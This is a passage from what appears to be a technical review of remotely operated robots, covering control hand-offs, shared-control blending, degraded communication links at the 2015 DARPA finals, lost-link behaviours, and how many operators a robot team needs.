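Handing control back follows the same sequence with the roles reversed. The operator brings the robot to a state it can hold, the software receives an update on what has changed, and the robot checks whether it can continue. One of Wolf and Diermeyer's experts stressed that the vehicle must tell the operator when self-driving is available again. Without that message, the operator may keep driving unnecessarily or hand control back to a robot that cannot move.

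Designers can choose how deliberate the return of control should be. In *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), a person supervises a robot arm that does jobs such as fitting a gear onto a shaft. The person presses a button to pause the arm, corrects it with a hand controller, then stops moving the controller to return control. This is quick and suits a laboratory bench. If the robot were beside a damaged reactor, an operator who stopped moving the controller to think could accidentally hand back control, so a separate button for returning control would be safer.

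The operator can also plan the return in advance. An operator who guides a vehicle by waypoints can mark where it should resume driving itself, as another of Wolf and Diermeyer's experts suggested. The vehicle then checks that it is back on its original route before it takes over, and the operator can still intervene.

The robot also needs a record of what the operator did. If the operator has opened a door and inspected a valve, the robot's map may still show the door as closed, and its task list may still include the inspection. Sensors can correct the map, but the operator may have to tick off the inspection by hand. The operator should then watch until the robot has completed its first action, since a bad plan often becomes visible only when the robot starts to move.

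Tests with an AI model as the supervisor suggest that handing control over and back deserves more attention. *Body and Soul* (2026) examined 35 attempts in which a robot had failed at a skill before the supervising model intervened. Afterwards, 11 succeeded, 22 remained unfinished and two were unclear. In five cases, the robot's control software could not find or select its target after regaining control. Elsewhere in the tests, the supervisor told a robot to fetch a spatula that it was already using to stir corn, which may have been a false alarm. A person with a clear view would probably not make that mistake, but could make a similar one after looking away for a few minutes. The failed attempts were presumably among the harder ones, so these numbers do not show that intervening made things worse.

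### Shared control as a gradual hand-off

Control does not have to switch all at once. In shared control, the software can blend both commands:

blended command = *w* × robot's command + (1 − *w*) × operator's command

The weight *w* is the robot's share of control, ranging from 0, when the operator has full control, to 1, when the robot does. Lowering *w* from 1 to 0 over three seconds would pass control to the operator without a jerk.

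Blending works badly when the operator and the robot have good but different plans. If the operator steers left around a pillar and the robot steers right, an equal blend of the two commands sends the robot straight into it. Pagliara and colleagues avoid this by giving either the operator or the robot full control within each step. This makes responsibility clear, but the operator cannot make a small correction without stopping the robot first.

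Shared control can still help. In *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020), expert operators finished a navigation task 30% faster with shared control than with teleoperation. The paper also reports 120% fewer collisions, which is impossible, so the size of that improvement is unclear.

Many systems increase *w* as the software becomes more confident about what the operator wants. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, point out that software can identify the goal correctly and still be bad at reaching it. Their rule takes both into account:

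*w* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ), where *x* = 5 × (αβ − 0.4) − δ

Here α is the software's confidence about the operator's intention, and β is its confidence that it can do the task. The last term, δ, measures disagreement between the two commands, from 0 if they point in the same direction to 1 if they are opposite. To estimate β, the software generates four extra versions of its planned movement. β is high if they are smooth and close together, and falls towards 0 if they scatter or wobble. Because this tests consistency, β can still be high when all four versions make the same mistake.

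Suppose the software is 90% confident about the goal (α = 0.9) but has little confidence in its own movement (β = 0.2). The operator pushes the arm left at 10 cm/s, and the robot's command is 10 cm/s to the right, so δ = 1. A fixed equal blend would hold the arm still. A rule that ignores β gives *w* ≈ 0.82, and the arm moves right at 6.4 cm/s. With β included, *w* falls to about 0.11, and the arm moves left at 7.8 cm/s.

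Under this rule, *w* stays between about 0.05 and 0.95, so neither party ever has complete control. An operator who needs the robot to stop contributing altogether needs a separate switch.

Du and colleagues tested four methods with 12 people, who used a small tabletop arm to move and stack cubes and Lego pieces. Each person made 16 attempts with a limit of two minutes.

| Method | Success rate |
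|---|---|
| Manual control | 83% |
| Fixed equal blend | 10% |
| Weight based on intention only | 44% |
| Weight based on intention and capability | 92% |

The evidence that the best blend outperforms manual control is weak. The blend succeeded in 44 of 48 attempts and manual control in 40 of 48, but everyone used manual control first, so practice may explain the difference. Manual control also produced smoother movements, and participants rated it about as highly as the blend.

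The differences among the blends are much more convincing, because Du and colleagues varied the order of those three methods. The blend that included capability succeeded more than twice as often as the one that used intention alone. The other two blends did far worse than no help at all, so a team should compare any shared control with plain teleoperation before using it in a hazardous place. The experiment involved no danger or remote site, and delayed video could make the operator's input to the blend less reliable.

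### Passing the robot to another operator

Long missions also require hand-offs between people. After the Fukushima accident, newly trained plant workers in protective suits controlled robots for many hours at a time. Even the experts in the 2020 shared-control experiment gradually tired during teleoperation.

Researchers seem to have studied hand-offs between operators much less than those between operator and robot. In a related experiment by Gao, Cummings and Solovey, teams ran 24 robots in a search-and-rescue task, and either shared all of them or gave each member half. When people share robots, one may take over, without any briefing, a robot that a teammate sent into a side room a minute earlier. The system in the experiment also alerted operators who had spent too long on one robot, and either suggested or forced a change. A forced change is dangerous if the robot is halfway up a staircase,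 so the software should first check whether the robot can hold its position.

An incoming operator is out of the loop in two ways, having neither driven the robot nor watched it. But the team usually knows when a shift will end and can choose a good moment. The following procedure applies the steps above to two people:

1. The outgoing operator brings the robot to a state it can hold and deals with any open help request.
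2. The outgoing operator explains where the robot is, what it is doing and why, what has already failed, and what is still uncertain.
3. They go through every unusual setting, such as disabled collision protection or a priority region on the map. Hector's gamepad has a reverse mode that swaps forwards and backwards, for example, and a newcomer who misses the small "R" on the screen will drive the wrong way.
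4. The incoming operator repeats the plan and points out the robot and its next destination on the map.
5. They exchange control aloud, as pilots do: "You have control." "I have control." Only one set of controls should work at any time, and the screen should show the new operator's name.
6. The incoming operator makes a small, harmless test movement, such as turning the camera.

The outgoing operator should stay until the incoming one has finished the first real manoeuvre, because questions tend to come up only then. If the robot adjusts its help requests to its operator's skill, someone also has to update the skill setting. Otherwise a novice may take over a robot that is still set for an expert and doesn't ask for help with problems an expert would notice.

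## Working over a slow, weak or lost link

Hand-offs work only if messages get through, but walls and distance often delay or block messages in the tunnels and damaged buildings where robots are most useful. The link may have high latency, which means messages take a long time to arrive, or low bandwidth, which means it carries little data per second. It may also be intermittent, working only in bursts, or lost, with nothing getting through.

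| Problem | Teleoperation | Shared picture | Hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The operator overshoots, or has to keep stopping to wait | The video shows where the robot was, not where it is | Possible if the robot can hold safely for longer |
| Low bandwidth | The operator drives with few or coarse images | Short facts arrive, but little of the context behind them | The robot can ask for help, but the operator needs longer to understand the problem |
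| Intermittent contact | Works only during the bursts | The operator gets snapshots and misses what happens in between | May have to wait for the next burst |
| Full loss | Impossible | The operator's and the robot's information drift apart | Impossible, so the robot must cope alone |

Low bandwidth affects pictures far more than commands. At 9,600 bits per second, a 100-byte command takes less than a tenth of a second to send, but a 100-kilobyte photograph takes 83 seconds. An operator with such a link can give a robot a waypoint but can't watch it drive there on live video. Maps use less bandwidth because the robot only has to send what has changed. The three-dimensional map that Bruemmer and colleagues tested in place of video also needed less bandwidth than video.

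Gaps in contact reduce the time available for a hand-off. If a 30-second gap began just as the robot at the sprung lever sent its alert, even an operator called in advance would need 48 seconds instead of 18, but the arm's motor would overheat after 30 seconds.

### Move and wait

People who operate a robot arm with a delay tend to make a short movement, stop until the picture catches up, and then make the next one. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators adopted this "move-and-wait" strategy spontaneously. Other early experiments suggested that a delay of only 0.3 seconds prevents people from steering continuously.

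The time the work takes is roughly

number of movements × (time per movement + round-trip delay)

If an operator needs 30 corrections of 3 seconds each to bring a gripper to a valve, the task takes 30 × 3 = 90 seconds with no delay. With a 3-second round-trip delay, it takes 30 × (3 + 3) = 180 seconds, half of it spent waiting.

Delay can slow real tasks much more. In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) had three students stack blocks, move a peg between holes and place a plate over a peg, using a remote arm and a television picture. To delay the picture by 3.5 seconds, he recorded it on one video machine and played the tape back on another. All three students began to move and wait without being told to, and the tasks took about ten times as long as without the delay. In the formula, a tenfold increase corresponds to movements of only 0.4 seconds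 each. Final positioning, which consists of many small movements, took up a larger share of the time with the delay.

The delay also made it harder to judge depth. Without it, the students could move the arm quickly back and forth around the target until its position looked right, but a 3.5-second delay made this impossible. They also struggled to keep still while they waited, since even breathing could shift the hand controller. An interface that ignored the controller between movements would prevent this. Sometimes they pressed the arm against the table and did not notice for several rounds of moving and waiting, because Black had switched off the force feedback.

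The best remedy is to reduce the number of waits. If the robot could reach the valve in five larger movements of 12 seconds each, the delay would add 15 seconds instead of 90, and the job would take 75 seconds in total.

The robot would have to make each of these longer movements without supervision, so it needs its own safeguard against mistakes. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues describe such a safeguard on their humanoid robot in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* Its software estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings, and froze the robot when it was about to push itself over. This gave the remote operator time to step in. The team credits the safeguard with preventing several falls, but does not say how often it froze the robot unnecessarily.

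### The link at the 2015 DARPA finals

The best-documented test of robots on a poor link is the 2015 final of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, run by the American defence research agency. Twenty-three teams each had up to an hour to get a robot through eight tasks, including driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. The operators sat about 400 m away.

*Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*, by IWL, the company that supplied the equipment for degrading the link, explains the rules. Outside the mock building, a robot could send its operators up to 300 million bits per second. Inside, this fast channel worked for only one second at a time, between blackouts of up to 30 seconds. A second channel worked continuously in both directions but carried only 9,600 bits per second. At that rate, it would have needed more than eight hours to send what the fast channel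 could send in one burst.

The teams did not know when the bursts would come. Some compressed a complete set of images and 3D measurements to send in a third of a second, then sent three sets every second so that at least one would get through. Others kept sending small test messages. When one arrived, the operators' computer signaled the robot over the slow channel to send its data. The blackouts got shorter during a run and stopped after 45 minutes, so a slow team could do its last indoor tasks with a much better view.

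Between bursts of data, operators could plan the next movement with a virtual robot in the last three-dimensional scan, check it from several angles and then send the command. Boston Engineering (2022), which led DARPA's chosen evaluation team, reports that highly trained teams that simulated movements first were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that did not. The evaluators did not assign teams to these methods, so better teams may simply have been more likely to build a simulator. An old scan can also look as solid as a new one, and the evaluators note that designers who bring such displays to ordinary rescue robots will have to decide when old scan points should disappear.

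In *Why So Many Robots Struggled with the DARPA Challenge*, Crowe (2015) reports that only three teams completed all eight tasks and points first to the degraded link as a cause. Atkeson and colleagues collected the teams' own reports, which suggest other causes. They found that each of the top six teams had made a major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Several teams also had software faults that extensive testing had missed.

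A poor view may have contributed to some of the operators' errors, but the reports do not separate those errors from others. No team ran the course with a full link for comparison, so we don't know how many points teams lost because of the restrictions. The robots of 2015 had far less capable software than current ones, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

### Does restricting bandwidth produce autonomy?

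DARPA restricted the link partly for realism and partly to change how the teams designed their robots. In its programme description, DARPA said that improving supervised autonomy should help non-experts control robots and allow effective operation despite low bandwidth, long delays and an intermittent connection. IWL says that the agency wanted to nudge teams to limit the operator's input. If the operator cannot see enough to steer the robot, the team has a strong reason to automate the steering.

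Jeffrey Bradshaw, one of the developers of coactive design, and his colleagues object that teams under such rules minimised communication at the expense of the mission. A message that would prevent a fall is worth sending even if it uses scarce bandwidth. The 2013 simulated contest partly supports their view, since the IHMC team won despite accepting a bandwidth penalty.

The objection seems strongest when a contest rewards teams for sending less data, as that one did. A fixed limit like the one in 2015 gives no points for staying below it, but it can still lead teams to design for the contest. The methods for catching one-second bursts are an example, though they could also help on a real link that comes and goes.

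Evidence from the finals is mixed on whether the data limit produced autonomy. IWL had the impression that the more successful robots used the least data, and took this as a sign of greater autonomy. Boston Engineering found little correlation between autonomy and performance, and its analysis of the teams' data use supported this. Some successful teams changed how their operators worked to fit the data limits, while others did not base their methods on the limits at all.

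The evaluators' finding deserves more weight, because they studied the interfaces as well as the data traffic. Low data use is also a poor measure of autonomy. An operator who places a virtual valve on a scan and sends its coordinates uses very little data but still makes the important decision.

Many teams seem to have worked roughly this way. Atkeson and colleagues say that no robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous, and that most teams relied on operators to locate objects. In their view, teams made up for weak perception software by relying too much on the operator and the slow channel that was always on. Some teams aimed for independence. Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session* reports that Team MIT chose to have as little contact with its robot as possible. Its leaders had been committed to autonomy for years, though, so the restricted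 link may not have changed their approach much.

Restricting the link therefore seems a good test of whether a team can work with a poor connection, but an unreliable way to make robots more autonomous. The evaluators also thought the restriction made the contest more realistic. In a real mission, however, a team should use whatever bandwidth it has if that improves the result.

### What the robot does when contact ends

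Planned blackouts are easier to handle than unexpected ones. On the second day of the finals, Atkeson and colleagues lost contact with their robot for at least six minutes in an area where the link should have been at full strength. The robot was standing in front of the stairs, and they had not programmed it to act on its own if communications failed, which they admit would have been easy to do.

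According to a rival team at the same university, the robot CHIMP lost contact while driving and crashed the car, although it could have stopped by itself. Their account is second-hand, but the runaway robot in Idaho in 2001 shows that the danger is real. A simple precaution is to make every driving command expire after, say, half a second, so that the robot stops unless new ones keep arriving.

Before entry, the team should choose how the robot will respond if it loses contact during each part of the mission, whether by stopping or by doing something else.

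| Behaviour | When it is safe | When it is dangerous | What the operator can assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | The robot is stable and the gap is likely to be short | It is on a slope, near a fire or carrying a load | It is close to its last reported position |
| Retreat to the last good link | It has a map of a clear way back | The route has become unstable, or its arm is attached to something | It should reappear at a known place by a known time |
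| Finish the task | Stopping halfway is riskier, as on a staircase | The task is irreversible or needs the operator's judgement | It is at the work site or has reached the agreed end point |
| Continue exploring | The area is large and the robot keeps enough charge to return | People may enter the area, or need its findings soon | Only when it should be back |

A robot may need several of these behaviours in one mission. If it loses the link on stairs, it could finish the climb and then hold. At a valve, it should not start turning the lever without a link, and if it has already started, it should do whatever the team has established is safe for that valve. If it is mapping an empty tunnel, it can continue for an agreed time. These recommendations are based on reasoning about the hazards, not on trials comparing the policies.

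Once the link has failed, the robot cannot tell the operator what it will do, so the operator has to know the rule already. The robot can include the rule in a short status message every second, such as "If link fails: hold 2 min, then return to door 9." The operator can then rely on the last message that arrived. Both sides should also treat missing messages as a sign of failure, because a link can fail in only one direction. The operator may still receive messages from a robot that no longer receives commands.

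A fixed rule also lets the operator calculate when a silent robot is overdue. Suppose the robot loses contact at 14:00, 40 m beyond door 9. It holds until 14:02 and then drives back at 0.5 m/s, which takes 80 seconds, so it should reappear at about 14:03. If the team allows twice the driving time for debris, it can treat the robot as missing at 14:05. Without the rule, the operator could not tell whether the robot was waiting, driving back or had tipped over.

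Retreating does not always restore contact. If a repeater has lost power, the last position where the robot had a link may no longer have one, so the robot needs a second destination, such as the entrance. If the fault is in the operator's equipment, returning to the entrance will not restore contact either.

When the link returns, the robot may receive commands that are no longer safe. An order to open a valve, for example, may have waited in a queue for six minutes while conditions changed. Commands that affect anything important should have an expiry time, and the robot should discard any that arrive after it. The robot should send a short report of where it is and what it has done before it sends pictures. The operator can then tell it what has changed outside before giving it a new task.

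### Relays, cables and robots that carry data

Teams can often extend the link instead of working without it. A relay node receives a radio signal and passes it on, so a chain of nodes can carry messages round corners that block a direct signal. A robot can drop nodes as it goes, but it has to drop each one before it loses contact with the previous one. If one node fails, the chain fails unless it has a second route.

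A tether, or cable, avoids the radio problem and can also supply power, but it limits how far the robot can go and can snag on debris or get caught under the tracks. After several corners, friction may make the cable hard to pull. The robot usually has to return the way it came to avoid leaving a loop behind, so tethers suit a known route better than a search through many rooms.

A third possibility is for robots to carry the data themselves. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, Team CSIRO Data61's robots could explore beyond radio range and synchronise afterwards. According to *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, a robot assigned to synchronise drives towards the base until it has uploaded all its data and downloaded everything new. Robots that meet underground also exchange data, so one robot can deliver another's findings along with its own.

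Suppose three robots work for an hour in an area four minutes' drive beyond radio range, and the operator wants two updates from each. If each robot delivers its own updates, the team makes six 8-minute round trips, which take 48 of its 180 minutes of robot time. If the robots pass their data to one courier, two round trips are enough and the total falls to 16 minutes, plus the time they need to meet. If the courier gets stuck, the updates are late, but the other robots still have their own copies.

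A robot that has to drive back to deliver its data cannot ask for help when it is stuck. Its reports are also several minutes old by the time they arrive, so a robot that finds a survivor should return at once instead of waiting for the next scheduled trip.

A returning robot can also send too much information at once. The team had set its detectors to miss as few objects as possible, so they produced many false alarms, and the reports from several robots would have overwhelmed the operator who checked them. For the final event, the robots therefore tracked the positions of detected objects themselves, which significantly reduced the number of reports they sent.

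For future missions like the one at the German chemical plant, Lichtenfeld and colleagues suggest letting ground or aerial robots act as relays, or using directional antennas or a private mobile-phone network. Each would have to be quick to set up and compatible with the robots that emergency services already own. They also propose a cheap, disposable sensor box that could support the operator and record data on board, so investigators could use the recordings afterwards even if the box could not transmit during the mission.

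Compatibility may have mattered as much as bandwidth at the chemical plant. Lichtenfeld and colleagues blame the loss of the research software on both the repeaters' proprietary interface and their limited capacity. A waypoint needs only a few bytes, and a robot that plans its own route does not have to send its laser measurements to the operator. If manufacturers left a small part of their radio channel open to other software, a team in the same position could at least send the robot a destination and receive its position.

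## Deciding how many people the team needs

A robot that can handle a lost link by itself needs less attention, so a team may want to send fewer people with it. Whether that is sensible depends on what the team wants from the robot. Taking people out of danger and employing fewer people are separate aims, though they are easy to confuse.

Nobody had to stand beside the reactor during the valve mission at the German chemical plant, but the job took more people than it would have by hand. One worker could have turned the lever if the reactor had been safe to approach. Instead, the mission needed the robot's operators, a drone crew, locksmiths and a plant employee.

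A team can also use fewer people without making anyone safer. If one operator takes over the screens of two colleagues who were already outside the danger zone, the number of people at risk stays the same. It may rise if the operator is overloaded and misses something, and a rescuer has to go in to check.

When operators work close to the hazard, a smaller team also means fewer people in danger. At a control post near a burning plant, for example, each extra person is one more to evacuate if the wind changes.

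### The case for a smaller team

Skilled operators are expensive and scarce. *ASAP-MO* reports that driving one robot well takes years of training, so a fire service may have five robots and only one expert. A rule of one expert per robot would leave four robots unused during a large accident, when the service needs them most.

Extra people also add coordination work. A team of three has three pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of six has 15. In the European firefighting exercise of 2011, overloaded radio channels and conflicting orders disrupted teamwork. One person who directs several robots knows the whole plan and can reassign a robot without briefing anyone.

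Sometimes people cannot help at all. Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues (2012), in *Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork*, give the example of NASA's Remote Agent, software for controlling spacecraft on distant missions. Radio signals take so long to travel there and back that the spacecraft has to deal with urgent problems by itself. Bradshaw and colleagues generally argue for closer teamwork, but they accept that minimising human involvement is sometimes appropriate.

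One way to let a single person direct many robots is to put a supervising program between the person and the robots. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe RoboLeader, a US Army research program that monitors several vehicles and suggests changes of plan to the operator. In simulated convoys, operators supervised a ground robot, a drone and a crewed vehicle while also watching for threats around their own vehicle. Short explanations of RoboLeader's suggestions helped them avoid relying on it when they shouldn't, but superfluous information worsened their performance. The operator of such a system has fewer decisions to make, but still has to judge whether the program's advice is good.

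### Autonomy depends on the task and the situation

Bradshaw and colleagues argue that autonomy results from the machine, the task and the situation together, rather than being a property of the machine. Even a very simple machine can work by itself if its task is limited enough, but no machine or person can handle every task alone.

A team can't decide how many operators to bring based only on a manufacturer's claim that a robot is autonomous, because how often the robot needs help depends on the conditions it is working in. For example, a robot running the same software may drive for an hour without help along an empty corridor but need help every three minutes after firefighters have laid hoses across the floor.

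Automation can also replace one kind of work with another. Bradshaw and colleagues compare this to letting a five-year-old help with the dishes. The adult washes fewer plates but has to watch the child, which may take at least as much effort. Likewise, an operator who no longer drives a robot may spend the time checking where it is going.

On this view, a team should judge autonomy by what people and robots achieve together. Suppose one operator can search 20 rooms in an hour with a group of robots, but wrongly reports one of them as empty. Two operators search 18 rooms in the same time and make no mistakes. The single operator looks more than twice as productive, at 20 rooms per person-hour compared with nine, but the pair has done the better job if the mistake leaves a survivor behind.

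The main disagreement is therefore over what to count. Employers can easily measure robots per operator, while the harm from a missed survivor or a damaged robot appears only occasionally. But someone could use the argument for judging the whole team to justify a crew of any size, so a team leader deciding how many people to call out needs something more definite.

### Fan-out

The best-known formula for sizing the team estimates fan-out, the number of robots one operator can manage at once. It uses how long a robot can work acceptably without attention (neglect time) and how long the operator needs to get it going again (interaction time).

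A robot needs the operator for this share of its time:

interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

If one operator's time is divided into shares of this size, the number of shares is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

With a neglect time of 4 minutes and an interaction time of 1 minute, fan-out is 4/1 + 1 = 5. The operator spends one minute on each of the five robots in turn, then returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

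This leaves no time for the operator to work out what a robot has been doing since they last looked. If regaining awareness adds a minute to each interaction, fan-out falls to 4/2 + 1 = 3, so the operator can manage only three robots even though the robots are no less capable.

The formula can help a team decide what to improve. With two-minute interactions, raising the neglect time from 4 to 6 minutes increases fan-out from 3 to 4. Keeping the neglect time at 4 minutes and shortening interactions to one minute increases it to 5. A display that quickly shows the operator what has happened may therefore help more than better driving software.

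More autonomy can reduce fan-out. If the software lets the robots work for 8 minutes but the operator needs 3 minutes to understand and solve each problem, fan-out is 8/3 + 1 ≈ 3.7. The operator could manage five robots when they needed help more often but had simpler problems.

*Teams*, part of an online survey of human–robot interaction, describes fan-out as an upper limit for identical robots that work independently. It presents the measure only as a guideline for designers, one that is not enough to determine when a robot should change its level of autonomy during a mission.

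### When several robots need help at once

The rotation among five robots works only if they need help one at a time. Barnes and colleagues say that neglect and interaction times are useful only when supervisors can predict how to schedule their attention, which is often impractical in combat. Supervisors of robots in burning buildings face a similar problem, because conditions there are not much more predictable.

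A standard queueing calculation shows how much this matters. In the table, both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with the same averages of 4 minutes and 1 minute. One operator helps the robots in the order they stop.

| Robots | Operator's time spent helping | Requests that arrive while the operator is busy | Average wait | Robots working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
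| 3 | 55% | 38% | 28 s | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 55% | 48 s | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 69% | 75 s | 3.2 |

With five robots, the operator is idle a fifth of the time, yet more than two-thirds of requests arrive while another robot is getting help. Adding the fifth robot raises the average number of working robots by less than 0.5, because all five spend longer waiting. An average wait of 75 seconds may be acceptable for robots on a flat floor, but it is much too long for an arm that can hold a sprung lever for only 30 seconds.

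The calculation also assumes that the robots stop independently, but in a real building one event can stop them all. If smoke fills a hall and all five robots ask for help, the last one waits four minutes if each interaction takes one minute, or eight if each takes two. The team would not be able to foresee this delay from an average based on quiet periods.

Fan-out also omits work that does not start with a stopped robot, such as checking pictures, answering the radio and planning ahead. The robots may also depend on each other, as when one relays another's signal, so a single failure can create two problems. Somebody also has to decide what counts as working acceptably. A robot that keeps moving but searches the wrong area may have a long neglect time only because nobody has noticed the mistake.

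### The safe human–robot ratio

A very different rule comes from experience at disaster sites. Robin Murphy, who took part in the robot response at the World Trade Center, and Jennifer Burke proposed a safe human–robot ratio in 2010:

number of people = number of vehicles + number of payloads + 1

A team needs one person to drive each vehicle, one to work each payload, and one more to look after the safety of the whole crew. A payload is equipment that somebody has to use or watch, such as a search camera or a gas sensor. A single ground robot with a search camera therefore needs three people.

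Driving and searching compete for attention. A driver has to watch the ground just ahead to keep the robot from getting stuck, while a searcher has to look for a hand or a piece of clothing in the rubble. A driver watching a screen also can't easily judge whether a nearby wall is about to fall, so the crew needs someone else to watch the surroundings. The robot may also be too heavy for one person to carry.

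*Teams* gives similar reasons for Murphy's view that search and rescue requires at least two operators: the demands of the task, the robot's physical form and the need to protect the operators. It reports that field trials with mature technology strongly supported this view, but competitions with more ambitious, less mature robots supported it only partly. Drone crews often divide the work in the same way, with a pilot flying and a second person managing the cameras and sensors.

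For five robots with one payload each, Murphy and Burke's rule gives 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 people, while fan-out in the first example gives one. The results differ because the rule is based on robots that people drive by hand, and fan-out on robots that mostly work alone. Fan-out also doesn't include a person to watch over the crew.

The safe ratio is a rule drawn from experience, and it dates from a time when robots could do much less by themselves. One person could drive several robots that navigate reliably, and detection software could reduce the number of people who watch cameras, but neither improvement protects the operators from a falling wall. A team that starts with this rule has to justify each person it removes, which seems safer than starting with one operator and adding people after something goes wrong.

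### Twelve search missions with and without direction

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* provides the most direct field evidence on the value of an operator. In four earlier cave runs, the team's operators had teleoperated the robots only 3.6% of the time. This suggested that the robots might manage a whole search alone, so the researchers planned a controlled comparison.

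The experiment consisted of twelve half-hour missions over three days at a test site in Brisbane. Most missions used three robots, and two used four. Each course contained 16 objects, and the layout changed every day. In the six missions without direction, the operator started the robots but could not intervene afterwards.

| Measure | With direction | Without direction |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
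| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to the first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from detection until the operator looked at it | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from looking at it until scoring | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Safety-related events | 2 | 3 |

The directed teams found 11% more objects and covered 11% more ground. Their operators sent robots to promising areas and helped them through narrow places. But the directed teams were slower to deal with what the robots found. The two average delays between a detection and a scored report added up to 3 minutes 24 seconds with direction and 1 minute 39 seconds without it. The researchers had not asked the operators to minimise these delays, but in a real search the extra time could matter to a survivor.

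Operators also rated the directed missions as significantly more demanding mentally and physically, with more time pressure and effort. One operator said that as soon as he picked up the joystick, he couldn't do anything else. If two robots needed driving at the same time, he had to choose one.

The comparison is weakened because only two operators took part, both experts on this system. The results may not apply to a firefighter with a day's training, who might find fewer objects by intervening badly. One of the experts recalled an earlier cave run in which operators who did not trust the robots took control and rolled them over.

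The directed run always came first, so by the second run the operator had already seen the course and some of the objects. This could make confirming detections easier and lower the workload. Such familiarity would tend to help the undirected missions, so it probably does not explain why the directed missions found more. However, the robots could have been more worn or had less charge by the second run, which could have hindered the undirected missions. Varying the order would have helped separate these explanations.

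People also confirmed detections in both conditions, but in the undirected missions they could not correct an object's type or position, even when the picture showed the mistake. One operator said he had secured a point in a directed mission by working out where an object was on the map. Some of the nine extra objects may therefore have come from better checking rather than better directions to the robots.

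The experiment is also of limited use for deciding staffing. Every mission had one operator, so it compared two jobs for the same person, not missions with and without an operator. A safety observer carrying an emergency stop also followed each robot, and one operator said he worried less about the robots because the observers were watching them. At a real disaster site, nobody could walk behind the robots, so either the operator would have to watch for danger or the team would have to accept more damage.

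The paper also gives inconsistent figures for manual driving. It reports that operators drove the robots by hand for an average of 2 minutes 3 seconds per directed mission and calls this 7.6% of mission time, but elsewhere it gives the teleoperation share as 1.25%. Two minutes 3 seconds is actually 6.8% of half an hour, or 2.3% if spread over three robots. All these figures are small, so the conclusion that operators rarely drove by hand still holds, but the figures are too inconsistent to use for calculating fan-out.

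The researchers report a 34% lower rate of safety events with direction, but that is two events against three, a difference too small to mean much. The difference in objects found is larger, though it comes from only six pairs of missions. Together with the interviews, it gives reasonable support for letting an expert intervene on difficult courses. The robots did about as well alone on the easier courses, and the operators said afterwards that they would intervene less on those.

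### One operator in a quarry

*MOSAIC* provides newer evidence on how busy a single operator gets. In February 2025, its researchers used a snowy Swiss quarry to rehearse a search for resources on the Moon. They planned to use three scout robots for exploring and two heavier ones for measurements. Water damaged one scout before the final 40-minute mission, so the operator directed the remaining four robots.

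The team completed 82.3% of its measurement tasks. By the researchers' measure, the robots worked autonomously 86% of the time, but the operator was busy for 78.2% of the mission, with 27.3% spent on monitoring, 31.4% on teleoperation and 19.5% on troubleshooting.

These figures are consistent because small demands from several robots add up for one person. On average, each robot needed someone to drive it for 8.45% of the mission. Across four robots, that adds up to about 34% of one operator's time.

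They also show how fan-out can mislead. The autonomy measure uses the same two quantities as fan-out. If each robot needs driving or troubleshooting 14% of the time, one operator should be able to manage 1/0.14, or about seven robots. But the operator with four robots was busy 78.2% of the time, and at that rate five robots would have kept the operator busy nearly all the time. Most of the difference is time spent monitoring, which the autonomy measure does not count.

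Losing a robot also made the operator's job harder, although a formula based on the number of robots would predict less work. The lost robot, a damaged scout, was the only one that could detect rocks automatically, so the operator had to mark points of interest by hand. Another robot had a software fault and accounted for much of the operator's driving and troubleshooting.

The label "single operator" leaves out other people. Scientists at a separate station examined the pictures and chose exactly where to measure, and the operator then adjusted the robot arm's position. Safety staff were also on site. This division of work resembles the separate payload role in the safe ratio, even though the robots did most of their own driving.

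The researchers conclude that the workload should be lower on long missions so that the operator can stay attentive when something fails. They recommend an automatic list of tasks in order of urgency and a second person who only teleoperates. They aim to manage about ten robots with two or three operators, or 3.3 to 5 robots per operator, which is much the same ratio as in the quarry. The larger team would gain specialised operators who can help each other, which may matter more than a higher ratio.

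This was one mission with unusual technical problems, and the researchers did not repeat it with two operators, so it cannot show how much a second person would have improved the results. But because it took place outdoors with real faults, it is a better guide to difficult missions than a demonstration in which every robot works.

### Two people and twelve robots

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory system with a much higher ratio of robots to people, in which two people oversee twelve robot arms at once. The arms practise jobs such as putting a beaker in a refrigerator or moving test tubes between racks, and the researchers train the control software on recordings of these attempts.

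One person, the teleoperator, stays in one place and uses a virtual-reality headset to take over an arm when it gets into difficulty. The other, the floor operator, walks among the arms, watches for trouble, calls for a takeover with a portable keyboard, and puts objects back in place after each attempt. Software can also call for a takeover.

Zhai and colleagues say this division reduces task switching and makes training easier. Learning to teleoperate well enough to produce good training data often takes weeks or months, so it makes sense to spare the teleoperator from picking up test tubes. After training, the software succeeded at the four jobs in 80% to 95% of attempts. That result supports the training method, but it does not show that two people are the right number, because the researchers did not compare crew sizes or divisions of work.

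The floor operator could not work this way at a hazardous site. In the laboratory, the operator can see twelve arms directly and walk over to one to reset its table, which avoids many of the difficulties of remote work. A laboratory arm can also stop and wait, and a failed attempt still produces a useful recording, whereas a failed attempt beside a damaged reactor could end the mission.

Specialised roles transfer to rescue missions better than the ratio of six robots per person does. One person could watch all the robots and decide which needs help first, while another drives. The person watching would have to rely on screens, and so would probably notice problems later than the floor operator in the laboratory did.

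The table shows who else the work depended on in each case.

| Mission | Robots | People directing or driving | Other people the work relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
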